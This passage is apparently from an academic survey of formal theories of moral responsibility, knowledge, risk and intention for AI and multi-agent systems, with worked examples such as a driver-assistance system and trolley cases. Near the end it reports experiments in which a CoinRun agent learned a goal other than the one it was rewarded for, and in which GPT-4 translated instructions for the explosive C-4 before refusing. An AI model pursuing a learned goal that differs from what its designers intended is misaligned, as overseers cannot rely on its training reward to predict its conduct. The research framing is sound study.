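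But the strong version excuses too much if the specification allows the environment to behave perversely. Suppose the car's detector is the agent and everything else is its environment. If the specification allows an assistant that brakes when the detector is silent and drives on when it signals, then signalling is not always at least as good as silence, so the detector has an excuse. It loses that excuse if the specification requires the assistant to brake whenever it gets a signal.

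Attributing responsibility after the event is harder, because a record shows what the environment did, not what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute responsibility if an alternative would have worked against *some* environment strategy that fits both the record and the specification. Jones's responsibility in Frankfurt's example therefore depends on whether the model allows Black not to intervene, as under Sergot's test.

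The definition of strong attribution also conflicts with the theorem behind the algorithm for checking it. Under the definition, the alternative strategy has to do at least as well as the agent's own against everything the environment might have done. The theorem covers only environment strategies that fit the record. The agent's own strategy failed against all of those, so any alternative that might have succeeded counts as better, and strong responsibility becomes the same as weak. For example, a robot that never waters its plant and sees no rain has an excuse under the definition but not under the theorem. The definition is preferable because an excuse should depend on what was possible when the robot chose.

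### Several values and the role of regret

At the junction, the vehicle has two values, avoiding a collision and crossing. In their 2024 paper, Parker and colleagues give each agent a ranked list of values stated in LTLf. Lower-ranked values matter only when outcomes do equally well on the higher-ranked ones. An agent is responsible for violating two values together only if a single alternative would have satisfied both.

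They define regret without numbers. After the event, an agent's regret relative to an alternative consists of the values it violated that the alternative would have satisfied, and those it satisfied that the alternative would have violated. A strategy's anticipated regret is the worst regret it could lead to across everything the other agents might do. They prove that a strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility if and only if it minimises anticipated regret.

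Suppose the vehicle ranks avoiding a collision above crossing. The other vehicle has not yet crossed, and the first vehicle can see what the other does before the second step.

| Strategy | Worst regret | Does another strategy dominate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | Colliding and failing to cross | No |
| Wait, then go regardless | Colliding and failing to cross | No |
| Wait, then go only if the other has crossed | Failing to cross | No |
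| Never go | Failing to cross | Yes |

Minimising regret rules out the first two strategies. Dominance rules out the last, because the third does at least as well whatever the other vehicle does. Only the third strategy, waiting to see whether the other vehicle has crossed, passes both tests. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one strategy always passes both.

Neither test is enough alone. Suppose the vehicle goes at once and collides with the other. It could be blamed for not waiting, but it has an excuse, because going at once would have been better than the cautious strategy if the other vehicle had waited both times. It has a similar excuse for rejecting each of the other strategies. *Weak responsibility* accepts such excuses, so under this definition the vehicle is not responsible for the collision. If avoiding a collision had been its only value, it would have had no such excuse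 for not choosing the strategy of never going.

If an excuse had to be as weighty as the accusation, being able to cross would not excuse a collision. But Parker and colleagues show that this requirement can lead to a cycle in which an agent should have preferred a second strategy to its first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. They recommend minimising both passive and weak responsibility instead, and suggest that an excuse may reduce responsibility without removing it.

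However, if two regret-minimising vehicles with the same values meet at the junction, each waits for the other and neither crosses. Regret depends only on the worst case, however unlikely. So even if needless stops were counted as a lesser evil, the car's assistant would still have to brake whenever the detector is silent.

### How early a missed chance can count

In all these accounts, a chance to prevent the outcome can count towards responsibility, however early it came. Yazdanpanah and colleagues search the whole history for a state in which a coalition had a safe strategy. In the LTLf accounts, the alternative can differ at any step from what the agent did.

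Looking back to earlier choices can reveal responsibility that the last choice alone does not. Dastani (2025), in *Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems*, traces one classic case to a 1925 article by McLaughlin. A traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy poisons the water in his canteen, a second later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. Once the water was poisoned, leaving it in the canteen would not have saved him, so if we look only at the last choice, nobody could have prevented his death. But at the start the two enemies could have saved him by both leaving the canteen alone, so on the backward definition they are responsible as a pair. Similarly, the driver who knows that she has epilepsy could have avoided injuring the cyclist only by deciding earlier not to drive.

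But the rule counts too many missed chances as grounds for responsibility. Suppose the king's chamberlain could have cancelled the meeting that morning but had no reason to. He had a strategy that would have kept the king alive without anyone else's help, so he is backward responsible by himself, whereas each of the leaders is responsible only as part of a group. If we judge minimality state by state, a modeller who starts the history earlier can add responsible groups but never remove any.

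One solution is to require a causal contribution as well as a missed chance. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance distinguish two cases in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. In the first, a guard contributes causally by loading the gun that a second guard uses to shoot an inmate. In the second, a doctor's absence leads to a patient's death, but the doctor is only strategically responsible because the paper does not count doing nothing as an actual cause. The paper also defines combined notions that require both causal and strategic responsibility.

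A combined test would clear the chamberlain, who did nothing to the wine. But it would also clear the absent doctor, who seems clearly responsible if he was on duty and knew that the patient needed him. We excuse the chamberlain because he had no reason to think that anyone's life depended on what he did, not because his chance to save the king came earlier than the doctor's chance to save the patient.

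## What the agent knew and the risk it took

The king's chamberlain has the excuse of ignorance. Philosophers call the requirement behind this excuse the epistemic condition. Logicians usually formalise it through what the agent knew for certain, and causal modellers through how likely the agent thought the outcome was.

### Having a strategy and knowing one

In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) distinguish having a strategy that prevents an outcome from knowing which strategy would do so. They use the example of a locked safe, which anyone standing at it can open by typing the right digits, though most people do not know the code. If the safe held the only antidote to a poison, we would hardly blame a bystander for failing to type the right code.

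The original definition of passive responsibility ignores this difference. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) revises it, using a traffic example. The brakes of a self-driving truck fail as it approaches a junction where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights and notices it is not slowing down. She can avoid the truck by either slowing down or speeding up, but which one works depends on the truck's exact speed, which she does not know.

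| | Car slows down | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's speed is low | Collision (actual) | No collision |
| Truck's speed is high | No collision | Collision |

She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, so the original definition makes her responsible. Under the revised definition, a coalition *C* is to blame for *p* if

- *p* is true;
- the members of *C* had actions that would have made *p* false, whatever the others did, in every initial state that *C* could not distinguish from the actual one.

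Each of her actions leads to a collision in one of the two rows, so she is not to blame. If the car were self-driving and received a radio signal giving the truck's speed, it could rule out the bottom row and would then be to blame for slowing down. Under the same requirement, the leader W is not to blame in the variant of the king's poisoning where W could have saved him by holding back but could not have known it.

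The definition concerns only what the agent knew before acting, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still to blame for the death.

Naumov and Tao pool the knowledge of a coalition's members. If we add the truck to the model as an agent that knows its own speed, the truck and the driver are jointly to blame, because between them they knew enough to avoid the collision. Gladyshev and colleagues think pooled knowledge is too weak a basis for blame, and require every member to know that the joint plan would work. Their version gives the better result here, since the truck's information never reached the driver.

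Excusing ignorance can reward people for not finding things out. Suppose the driver's car had a receiver for such signals, but she had switched it off that morning. When she reaches the junction, she still does not know the truck's speed, so she is excused if the game starts there. She is not excused if the game starts in the morning, because leaving the receiver on and following the signal would have worked at either speed. A modeller who wants to count avoidable ignorance against an agent therefore has to include the earlier choice that led to it.

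Sometimes one agent knows how another could prevent harm. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) discusses the killing of a young woman, Tatiana, by Poddar. Her parents could have protected her, but only if they had known roughly when an attack was likely. The university knew what the parents could do, but the parents themselves did not. The paper treats this second-order knowledge as the basis of a duty to warn. In the car case, the manufacturer might know that the detector can fail silently and that an attentive driver could compensate. If the driver has never heard of the fault, the manufacturer is in the university's position.

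### Knowing and unknowing action

The law distinguishes more states of mind than knowledge and ignorance. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, starts from the categories of American criminal law, listed here from most to least culpable:

- *Purposefully*: bringing about the result is the agent's conscious aim.
- *Knowingly*: the agent is certain that its conduct will have the result.
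- *Recklessly*: the agent is aware of the circumstances and goes ahead where a law-abiding person would not.
- *Negligently*: the agent is unaware of the circumstances and consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware of them.
- *Strict liability*: the agent's state of mind does not matter.

Broersen formalises all of these except the first, which requires an account of intention.

In this version of STIT logic, [*i*]*p* means that agent *i*'s choice guarantees that *p* will be true at the next moment. K[*i*]*p* means that *i* knows that its choice guarantees this, so *i* *knowingly* sees to it that *p*. We do many things unknowingly. Someone who sends an email knows they are sending it, but the act also guarantees many things they are unaware of. Agents in this logic cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment, so they can know something about the next moment only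 if their own choice guarantees it.

In Broersen's main example, a train passenger who unknowingly carries a dangerous disease sits next to someone and fatally infects him. The passenger guaranteed the infection and could have sat elsewhere, but Broersen denies that the passenger committed even a guilty act, because he did not know what he was doing.

To define obligations, Broersen adds a marker V for a violation. An agent is obliged to bring about *p* if every choice that fails a certain test guarantees V. The test depends on the state of mind. In the table, *p* is the lawful outcome, that nobody is infected.

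| Category | The agent commits a violation if | Does the passenger? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[*i*]*p*: its choice does not guarantee *p* | Yes |
| Strict liability (weaker form) | [*i*]¬*p*: its choice guarantees that *p* is false | Yes |
| Recklessly | ¬K[*i*]*p*: it does not know that its choice guarantees *p* | Yes |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | K¬[*i*]*p*: it knows that its choice does not guarantee *p* | No |
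| Knowingly | K[*i*]¬*p*: it knows that its choice guarantees that *p* is false | No |

The test for recklessness wrongly counts some agents as reckless when they were unaware of the risk. In this logic an agent can know only what is true, so an agent that fails to guarantee *p* also fails to know that it guarantees *p*. Everyone who violates the main strict-liability obligation therefore violates the recklessness obligation too, including a passenger who had no idea that he was ill. This means strict liability allows at least as many excuses as recklessness, although Broersen says it should allow the fewest. The intermediate test, K¬[*i*]*p*, is closer to Broersen's description of a reckless agent as one that knows its action does not exclude an unlawful outcome.

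Even the intermediate test misses ordinary recklessness. Suppose the passenger has symptoms and is waiting for a lab result. He may be healthy, in which case sitting down would infect nobody, so he does not *know* that his choice fails to guarantee the other person's safety. He is therefore not reckless under the intermediate test. The car's assistant, like the original passenger, is reckless under Broersen's test but not under the intermediate one. Broersen's test also counts as reckless any vehicle that moves when it cannot rule out a hidden obstacle. Neither test distinguishes a serious risk from a negligible one.

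Negligence is also difficult to express. Broersen treats it as a form of strict liability, since the agent's actual knowledge does not matter in either case. But a court still has to decide what a reasonable person would have known. One could represent this with a second set of possible worlds, those that a reasonable agent in the same position could not have ruled out.

In all five tests, an agent can commit a violation without knowing that the obligation exists, which matches the legal principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. For obligations the agent is aware of, Broersen also requires it to bring about V knowingly. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) extends this approach with operators for belief and intention.

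### Probabilities and the cost of acting otherwise

Causal modellers can use probabilities to distinguish serious risks from negligible ones. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe an agent's state of mind with a set of causal models and contexts that the agent considers possible, the probability of each before the agent acts, and a utility function that ranks the results.

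For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and an outcome *p*, they first measure how much more likely *a* makes the outcome:

δ(*a*, *a′*, *p*) = max(0, Pr(*p* if *a*) − Pr(*p* if *a′*))

δ is defined for one particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a δ of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

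However, δ alone is too harsh. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1 for Tom's death, but we do not usually blame Bob for staying alive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more. With *c*(*a*) for the cost of *a*, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

db(*a*, *a′*, *p*) = δ(*a*, *a′*, *p*) × (N − max(0, *c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*))) / N

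The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. Costs may include effort, time, danger and distress. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters.

The modeller's choice of N can determine the result. Suppose doing nothing has a cost of 0 for Bob and giving up his life has a cost of 90. His blameworthiness is then 0.1 if N is 100 and 0.91 if N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation but give no rule for choosing it. The formula is therefore better for comparing actions within one model than cases across models.

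The probabilities also need not be the agent's own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. A doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings may believe that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject the agent's estimate. For the doctor, they use the probabilities he should have had, as the law does for negligence.

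Blameworthiness in this sense does not depend on whether the outcome is bad. If Bob could easily have shot Tom but did nothing, the formula makes him fully blameworthy for Tom's being alive. Bob does not deserve praise either, since we expect people not to shoot each other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy action only with a default action, often doing nothing, and give more praise when the action required a sacrifice.

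### The chance of the outcome and the chance of causing it

δ measures how much an action raised the chance of the outcome. Braham and van Hees instead consider whether the agent could have done more to avoid *causing* it. Beckers restates their idea in terms of probability, so that an agent meets the epistemic condition if it believed that another action was less likely to cause the outcome.

The two conditions usually agree, but Beckers gives a case where they conflict. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators. The first detonator works if only the first switch is on, the second if only the second switch is on, and the third whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second assassin turns on his own switch, the first does not, and the bomb explodes.

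If the first switch is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb whatever the second assassin does. Turning on the second switch then contributes nothing, but leaving it off lets the first detonator work as well and is therefore a cause of the explosion. If the first switch is off, the bomb explodes only if the second assassin turns on the second switch.

| Second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
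|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave it off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Beckers thinks the agent is clearly responsible, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. He is not responsible under the condition attributed to Braham and van Hees, because he minimised the chance of causing the explosion.

This is a good objection to the restated condition but not to Braham and van Hees's own theory. In their games, the outcome depends directly on the players' strategies, with no detonator in between. The bomb explodes if either switch is on, so turning a switch on is always a causal factor and leaving it off never is. Their theory therefore makes the second assassin responsible. The conflict arises only when their condition is applied to causal models with intermediate steps.

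The chance of the outcome is not enough either. Suppose each of ten members of a firing squad is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. No member thinks that holding fire would make the death less likely, so if only that matters, nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable and combines the two conditions. An agent that does *a* is responsible for outcome *o* if *a* caused *o* under his CNESS definition and there was an alternative *a′* such that, by the agent's own probabilities, either

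- *o* was more likely given *a* than given *a′*; or
- *o* was equally likely given *a* and *a′*, but *a* was more likely than *a′* to cause *o*.

This definition also handles the version of Frankfurt's case in which Jones poisons Smith, because it considers what Jones believed he could avoid instead of what he could actually avoid. Jones knew nothing of Black and believed that Smith would live if he did not poison him, so he meets the first condition, even though he could not have saved Smith. If he had known about Black, he would have met the second condition.

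But Beckers is too strict in giving priority to the chance of the outcome. Suppose an executioner can either use an old machine, which fails one time in a thousand, or refuse. He knows that if he refuses, a colleague will use a new machine that never fails. He uses the old machine, and the prisoner dies. His choice made the death slightly less likely than refusing would have, so he meets neither condition and, under Beckers's definition, is not responsible for a death he knowingly caused. We might excuse him from blame because he chose the option that gave the prisoner a small chance of surviving. It is much less plausible that he was not responsible at all, especially since Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame.

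### How much risk the assistant took

The car's assistant knew that braking whenever the detector was silent would prevent a collision, so adding a knowledge requirement to the strategic test does not excuse it.

This strategy would usually achieve little. Suppose that when the detector is silent, there is a 0.001 chance of an obstacle it has failed to report, and that the driver is distracted with probability 0.3, whether or not there is an obstacle. If the assistant keeps driving, the chance of a collision is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, and braking reduces it to 0.

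The assistant is still responsible under Beckers's definition, because driving on caused the collision and any reduction in risk is enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives it a blameworthiness of at most 0.0003, or 0.00015 if the cost of a needless stop is half of N. The two results are compatible because Beckers leaves the cost of acting otherwise to a theory of blame. Together they make the assistant responsible for the collision but hardly to blame for it, which is a more reasonable verdict than the strategic test gives alone.

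This is less reassuring for whoever chose the assistant's policy. If a fleet of such cars faces 10,000 independent situations like this one, the chance of at least one collision is about 95%. Braking every time would prevent any collision but cause almost 10,000 needless stops. A risk that is negligible in a single decision can be serious when a manufacturer makes the same decision for every car it sells. The manufacturer may also have options that a model of the assistant's choice leaves out, such as adding a second detector.

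### Responsibility when no harm occurs

Most of the definitions so far assign responsibility only if the bad outcome occurred. Gladyshev and colleagues drop this requirement, pointing out that the law punishes people for reckless driving or for leaving a gun where a child can reach it, even if nobody gets hurt. On this view, the grandfather who left his gun unlocked would be responsible for endangering the girl even if she had lived.

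They define three kinds of responsibility for risk. Each requires that all members of a group knew of a joint action that would have met the standard, and that no smaller group had such an action.

- *Threshold*: the group let the risk exceed a fixed level when it could have kept the risk at or below that level.
- *Least risk*: the group could have made the risk lower than it did.
- *Risk increase*: the group raised the risk above what it was before acting, when it could have avoided doing so.

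Gladyshev and colleagues use two examples. In the first, a medical adviser chooses one of three treatments for a patient who has a 0.60 chance of dying if untreated. In the second, a self-driving car on a motorway can keep its speed, speed up or stop in a parking area. Before it chooses, the risk of an accident is 0.001. The table uses their threshold of 0.001 for the car and an illustrative threshold of 0.30 for the patient.

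| Choice | Risk after the choice | Threshold | Least risk | Risk increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.55 | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Treatment B | 0.30 | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Treatment C | 0.10 | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Keep speed | 0.001 | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Speed up | 0.005 | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
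| Stop | 0 | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The ordinary strategic definition gives poor results in both examples. It never makes the medical adviser responsible, because no treatment is certain to save the patient. It makes the car responsible for an accident even if the car only kept its speed, because stopping would have prevented it, but not responsible for anything if the car speeds up and no accident follows.

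None of the three new definitions works well for both examples. The least-risk definition correctly rules out the adviser's choice of treatment A when C is available, but it also requires the car to stop. The risk-increase definition lets the car keep its speed but excuses the adviser for choosing A. A fixed threshold can give sensible results for both only if someone sets a suitable level for each situation, and Gladyshev and colleagues note that laws against endangerment rarely specify one. They consider their logic, which can express all three definitions, a bigger contribution than any single definition.

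The risk-increase definition has a further weakness, because it compares the risk only with the risk one step earlier. A car that speeds up raises the risk to 0.005 and is responsible at that step. If it then holds that speed, the risk stays at 0.005 but the car is no longer responsible. The logic can express comparisons over a fixed number of steps, but the modeller has to choose how far back to look.

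Like the car on the motorway, the car's assistant does not increase the existing risk by driving on when the detector is silent, but driving on is not the safest choice. Gladyshev and colleagues suggest a version of the least-risk definition that tolerates a small extra risk. A tolerance of 0.001 would excuse the assistant, but it would also excuse an agent that could have removed the same risk without any drawback, for example by switching on its headlights. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cost term handles this better because it excuses a small risk only to the extent that avoiding it would have had drawbacks. Their formula can also measure blame for the risk itself, because it does not require the outcome to occur.

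### What a learned policy can know

These definitions need either a set of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart or a probability for each world. What the assistant could distinguish is easy to state when its only input is an on-off signal from a detector. It is much harder to state for a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that a system acquires through training, because the policy may turn camera images directly into steering commands and nobody may have specified what it should recognise.

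One option is to treat two situations as indistinguishable to a policy if they produce exactly the same inputs. The policy then knows everything that its inputs imply, which attributes too much knowledge to it. For example, two images may differ in a few pixels because a pedestrian is standing in the shadows in one of them, but existing systems may all be unable to detect the difference.

Another option is to say that a policy cannot distinguish two situations if it responds to them in the same way. This makes bad training an excuse, because a worse-trained policy would know less. A policy that drives on whether or not the car ahead shows its brake lights would not know about the lights, so it would not be to blame for ignoring them.

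Probabilities raise the same problem. Some systems calculate an explicit probability of a collision, which we could use in Beckers's definition, but a policy that maps images to steering commands need not contain one. We could try to infer its beliefs from its behaviour by assuming that it maximises expected utility, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's agents do, but different combinations of beliefs and utilities may explain the same behaviour. A car that drives on when the detector reports nothing may treat hidden obstacles as very rare, or it may give little weight to collisions, and we would judge these cases differently.

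The most practical solution is to judge the policy like the doctor who did not read the warnings, by the probabilities it should have had. For a machine, these could be the estimates a well-designed system would make with the same sensors and reaction time. Engineers can test whether a policy meets this standard without deciding whether it knows anything. If it falls short, the failure lies with the people who trained and approved it, whereas the doctor was at fault for being lazy. They can be identified as responsible in a formal model only if it includes their choices.

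## What the agent intended

Probabilities and costs do not show why an agent acted. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If the bystander pulls the lever, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes him fully blameworthy for the man's death, since the man would otherwise have lived. The formula does not account for the bystander's aim, which was to save the five people rather than to kill the man.

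In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The number of deaths is the same, but people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible. The man's death now seems to be a means of saving the five, rather than a side effect as it was before.

The legal text *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* distinguishes intended effects from foreseen side effects by the agent's reasons. An agent acts in order to bring about an intended effect. She expects a side effect, and may even want it, but does not act in order to bring it about. The doctrine of double effect uses this distinction to decide when a harmful act is permissible. In the version Chappell quotes in *What Have I Done?*, the act must not be bad in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the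 means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

### Would the agent have acted anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea is roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the act made no difference to that outcome. Formally, they compare an action *a* with a reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing *a* if the variable belongs to some set *S* such that

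- if everything in *S* kept the value that *a* would give it, some alternative would have at least as much expected utility as *a*;
- no smaller part of *S* has this property.

The agent intended a particular value of the variable if it also thought that value was possible and no other value it thought possible was better.

Suppose each death has a utility of −1 and the effort of pulling the lever −0.1. Pulling then has a utility of −1.1 and doing nothing −5. For each result of pulling, the table shows the utility doing nothing would have if that result were guaranteed. The bystander intends the result if this utility is at least −1.1.

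| Case | Guaranteed result | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trolley | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Ordinary trolley | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with separate variables for hitting and killing | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, with separate variables | The trolley stops | 0 | Yes |
| Loop, with separate variables | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with one variable for both | The man dies | −1 | Yes |

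The definition separates the two trolley cases, but whether the bystander intends the death in the loop depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable for the hit and the death is appropriate if the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Otherwise, the hit and the death are separate variables, and he can say he needed only a body on the track. That is a poor defence, and this model explains the common judgement only if we count being hit by a trolley as a harm in itself.

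The definition uses sets because people can act for several reasons. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that kills Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If only one death were guaranteed without the bomb, he would still plant it to cause the other. He would have no reason to plant it if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

What the agent intended also depends on the choice of reference set. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10, his shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. He saves George because that is worth 9 to him, while saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to spare his shoes. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends both.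 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including what society regards as the moral choice, but then a finding about his motives depends partly on a judgement about what he should have done.

An agent can intend an outcome without being at all blameworthy for it. Suppose Jones knows that if he does not poison Smith, Black will make him shoot Smith. Smith's death has utility 100 for Jones, poisoning him has utility -1, and shooting him has utility -10. The total is 99 if Jones poisons Smith and 90 if he refuses. If Smith's death were guaranteed and Jones were also spared the shooting, refusing would give him 100. Both guarantees are needed to make refusing the better choice, so Jones intends the death. But his blameworthiness is 0, because he could not have made the death less likely. The bystander at the lever is in the opposite position, fully blameworthy for a death he did not intend. Halpern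 and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention and blameworthiness as separate components of moral responsibility because they think it is unclear how to combine them.

### Intention in STIT logic

Broersen left purposeful action out of his account of criminal law, but took it up in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011). The paper distinguishes what an agent's choice brings about, what the agent knows it is bringing about, and what it brings about intentionally. Ramírez Abarca expresses Broersen's distinction between causal, informational and motivational responsibility in formulas, where I*p* means that agent *i* intends *p* and K*p* means that *i* knows *p*.

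| Category | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [*i*]*p* ∧ ◇[*i*]¬*p* | *p* ∧ ◇[*i*]¬*p* |
| Informational | K[*i*]*p* ∧ ◇K[*i*]¬*p* | *p* ∧ K¬[*i*]¬*p* ∧ ◇K[*i*]¬*p* |
| Motivational | K[*i*]*p* ∧ I[*i*]*p* ∧ ◇K[*i*]¬*p* | *p* ∧ K¬[*i*]¬*p* ∧ I¬[*i*]¬*p* ∧ ◇K[*i*]¬*p* |

An agent has active motivational responsibility if it knowingly and intentionally guaranteed the outcome and could knowingly have prevented it. Its responsibility is passive if it knowingly and intentionally refrained from preventing the outcome.

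An intention in this logic is a set of possible histories, drawn from those the agent could not rule out before acting. I*p* is true if *p* holds in every history in at least one of the agent's intentions. Any two intentions must share at least one history, so they are consistent with each other.

Ramírez Abarca mentions a murder trial in which the defendant drove into a traffic officer at a school crossing. Suppose she could have avoided killing him by braking or steering round him, but drove straight on.

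- If the sun was in her eyes and she did not know he was there, she is only causally responsible.
- If she saw him and knew she would kill him, but intended only to get past the crossing, she is informationally responsible too. Her intention includes histories in which she steers round him, so it is not an intention to kill.
- If she intended to kill him, she is also motivationally responsible.

If she could not have steered round him, every history in which she gets past the crossing is one in which she kills him, so by intending to get past she also intends his death. In this logic, an agent intends everything it knows to be inseparable from what it intends. The bystander in the ordinary trolley case therefore intends the man's death, contrary to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict. The result is closer to what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects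 of what someone directly intends. For example, a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to murder the passengers. But a logic with this property cannot express the difference between the ordinary trolley case and the loop case.

Requiring knowledge creates another problem. A bomber who does not know whether his fuse works does not know that his choice guarantees an explosion. If the bomb goes off, he is only causally responsible, although his purpose was to kill. In an earlier version, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen require only I[*i*]*p* for motivational responsibility, which would include him. However, their scale of praise and blame ranks intention without knowledge below knowledge without intention. This makes the bomber less to blame than someone who knowingly causes a death as a side effect, which is hard to accept. Broersen's 2011 paper offers a better starting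 point because it represents unsuccessful actions and attempts by replacing knowledge with weaker attitudes.

### Testing machines for intentions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to machine-learning systems. In this version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

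Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. In their example, a recommender system is rewarded when a user watches its videos. The system does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the original definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. They avoid this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular circumstances, so that the system intends the user to watch only where its choice of video made the difference.

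They also offer a proof that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same whatever it did. If Jones knows about Black, he is a counterexample, because the calculation above works equally well under their definition. The proof fails because it uses a but-for test where the Halpern-Pearl definition would allow other facts to be held fixed. Their definition gives the more plausible answer, that Jones intends to kill Smith.

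Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and breaks ties in a particular way.

They use the results of earlier experiments to apply the test to an agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. They also try it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

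| System and task | What the observer guarantees | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level | The coin is directly in front of it | Still runs to the end | Did not intend to get the coin |
| CoinRun agent trained with the coin in varied places | The coin is directly in front of it | No longer heads for the end | Intended to get the coin |
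| GPT-4, asked about taking aspirin for a possible heart attack | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | Intended the user to get medical help |
| GPT-4, told to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | Intended the user to say it |
| GPT-4, with the same instruction | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | Did not intend the user to say "apple" |
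| GPT-4, asked to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses, having translated them before | Intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

In another conversation, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user first towards "monkey" and then "banana", which fits the idea that an agent intends the means as well as the end.

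The GPT-4 results are demonstrations from individual conversations and do not measure how often the model behaves this way. The C-4 case also shows how the test can mislead. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the new sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. A control would be to name C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If the model still refused, its refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

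### Does responsibility need intention?

To ascribe an intention to a machine under these definitions, we need three premises:

1. The machine has a utility function, or at least preferences stable enough for one to describe its choices.
2. The modeller can identify these preferences, or infer the intention from behaviour without them.
3. The modeller's variables match the distinctions on which the machine's behaviour depends.

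The first premise is an idealisation even for people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not "have" complete utility functions and that maximising expected utility may not be the right decision rule. A language model's apparent goals can change with a single instruction, as in the banana game, so any preferences we ascribe to it may hold only for one conversation.

Reading a machine's utilities from the reward its designers used in training does not satisfy the second premise, because the machine may have learned a different goal. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. The behavioural test avoids this mistake but counts too many systems as having intentions. A thermostat would intend the room to be warm, because it turns off the heating when the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test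 may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

The C-4 case gives a reason to doubt the third premise, because the observer's description of the instructions may not have matched the model's. Ward and colleagues make the same point with the example of a man who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, but the man did not intend to kill the person in front of his car.

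Even where all three premises hold, intention may add little. Suppose the car's assistant values avoiding a needless stop at 1 and a collision at −1,000. With the 0.0003 chance of a collision calculated earlier, driving on is worth 0.7 and braking 0. If braking also avoided the delay, it would be worth 1 and the assistant would brake, so the assistant intends to avoid the delay. If braking led to a collision in the same circumstances as driving on, it would be worth −0.3 and the assistant would still drive on, so it does not intend the collision. The same would be true of a much more reckless assistant that gained nothing from the collision itself, so a theory that required intention would excuse both.

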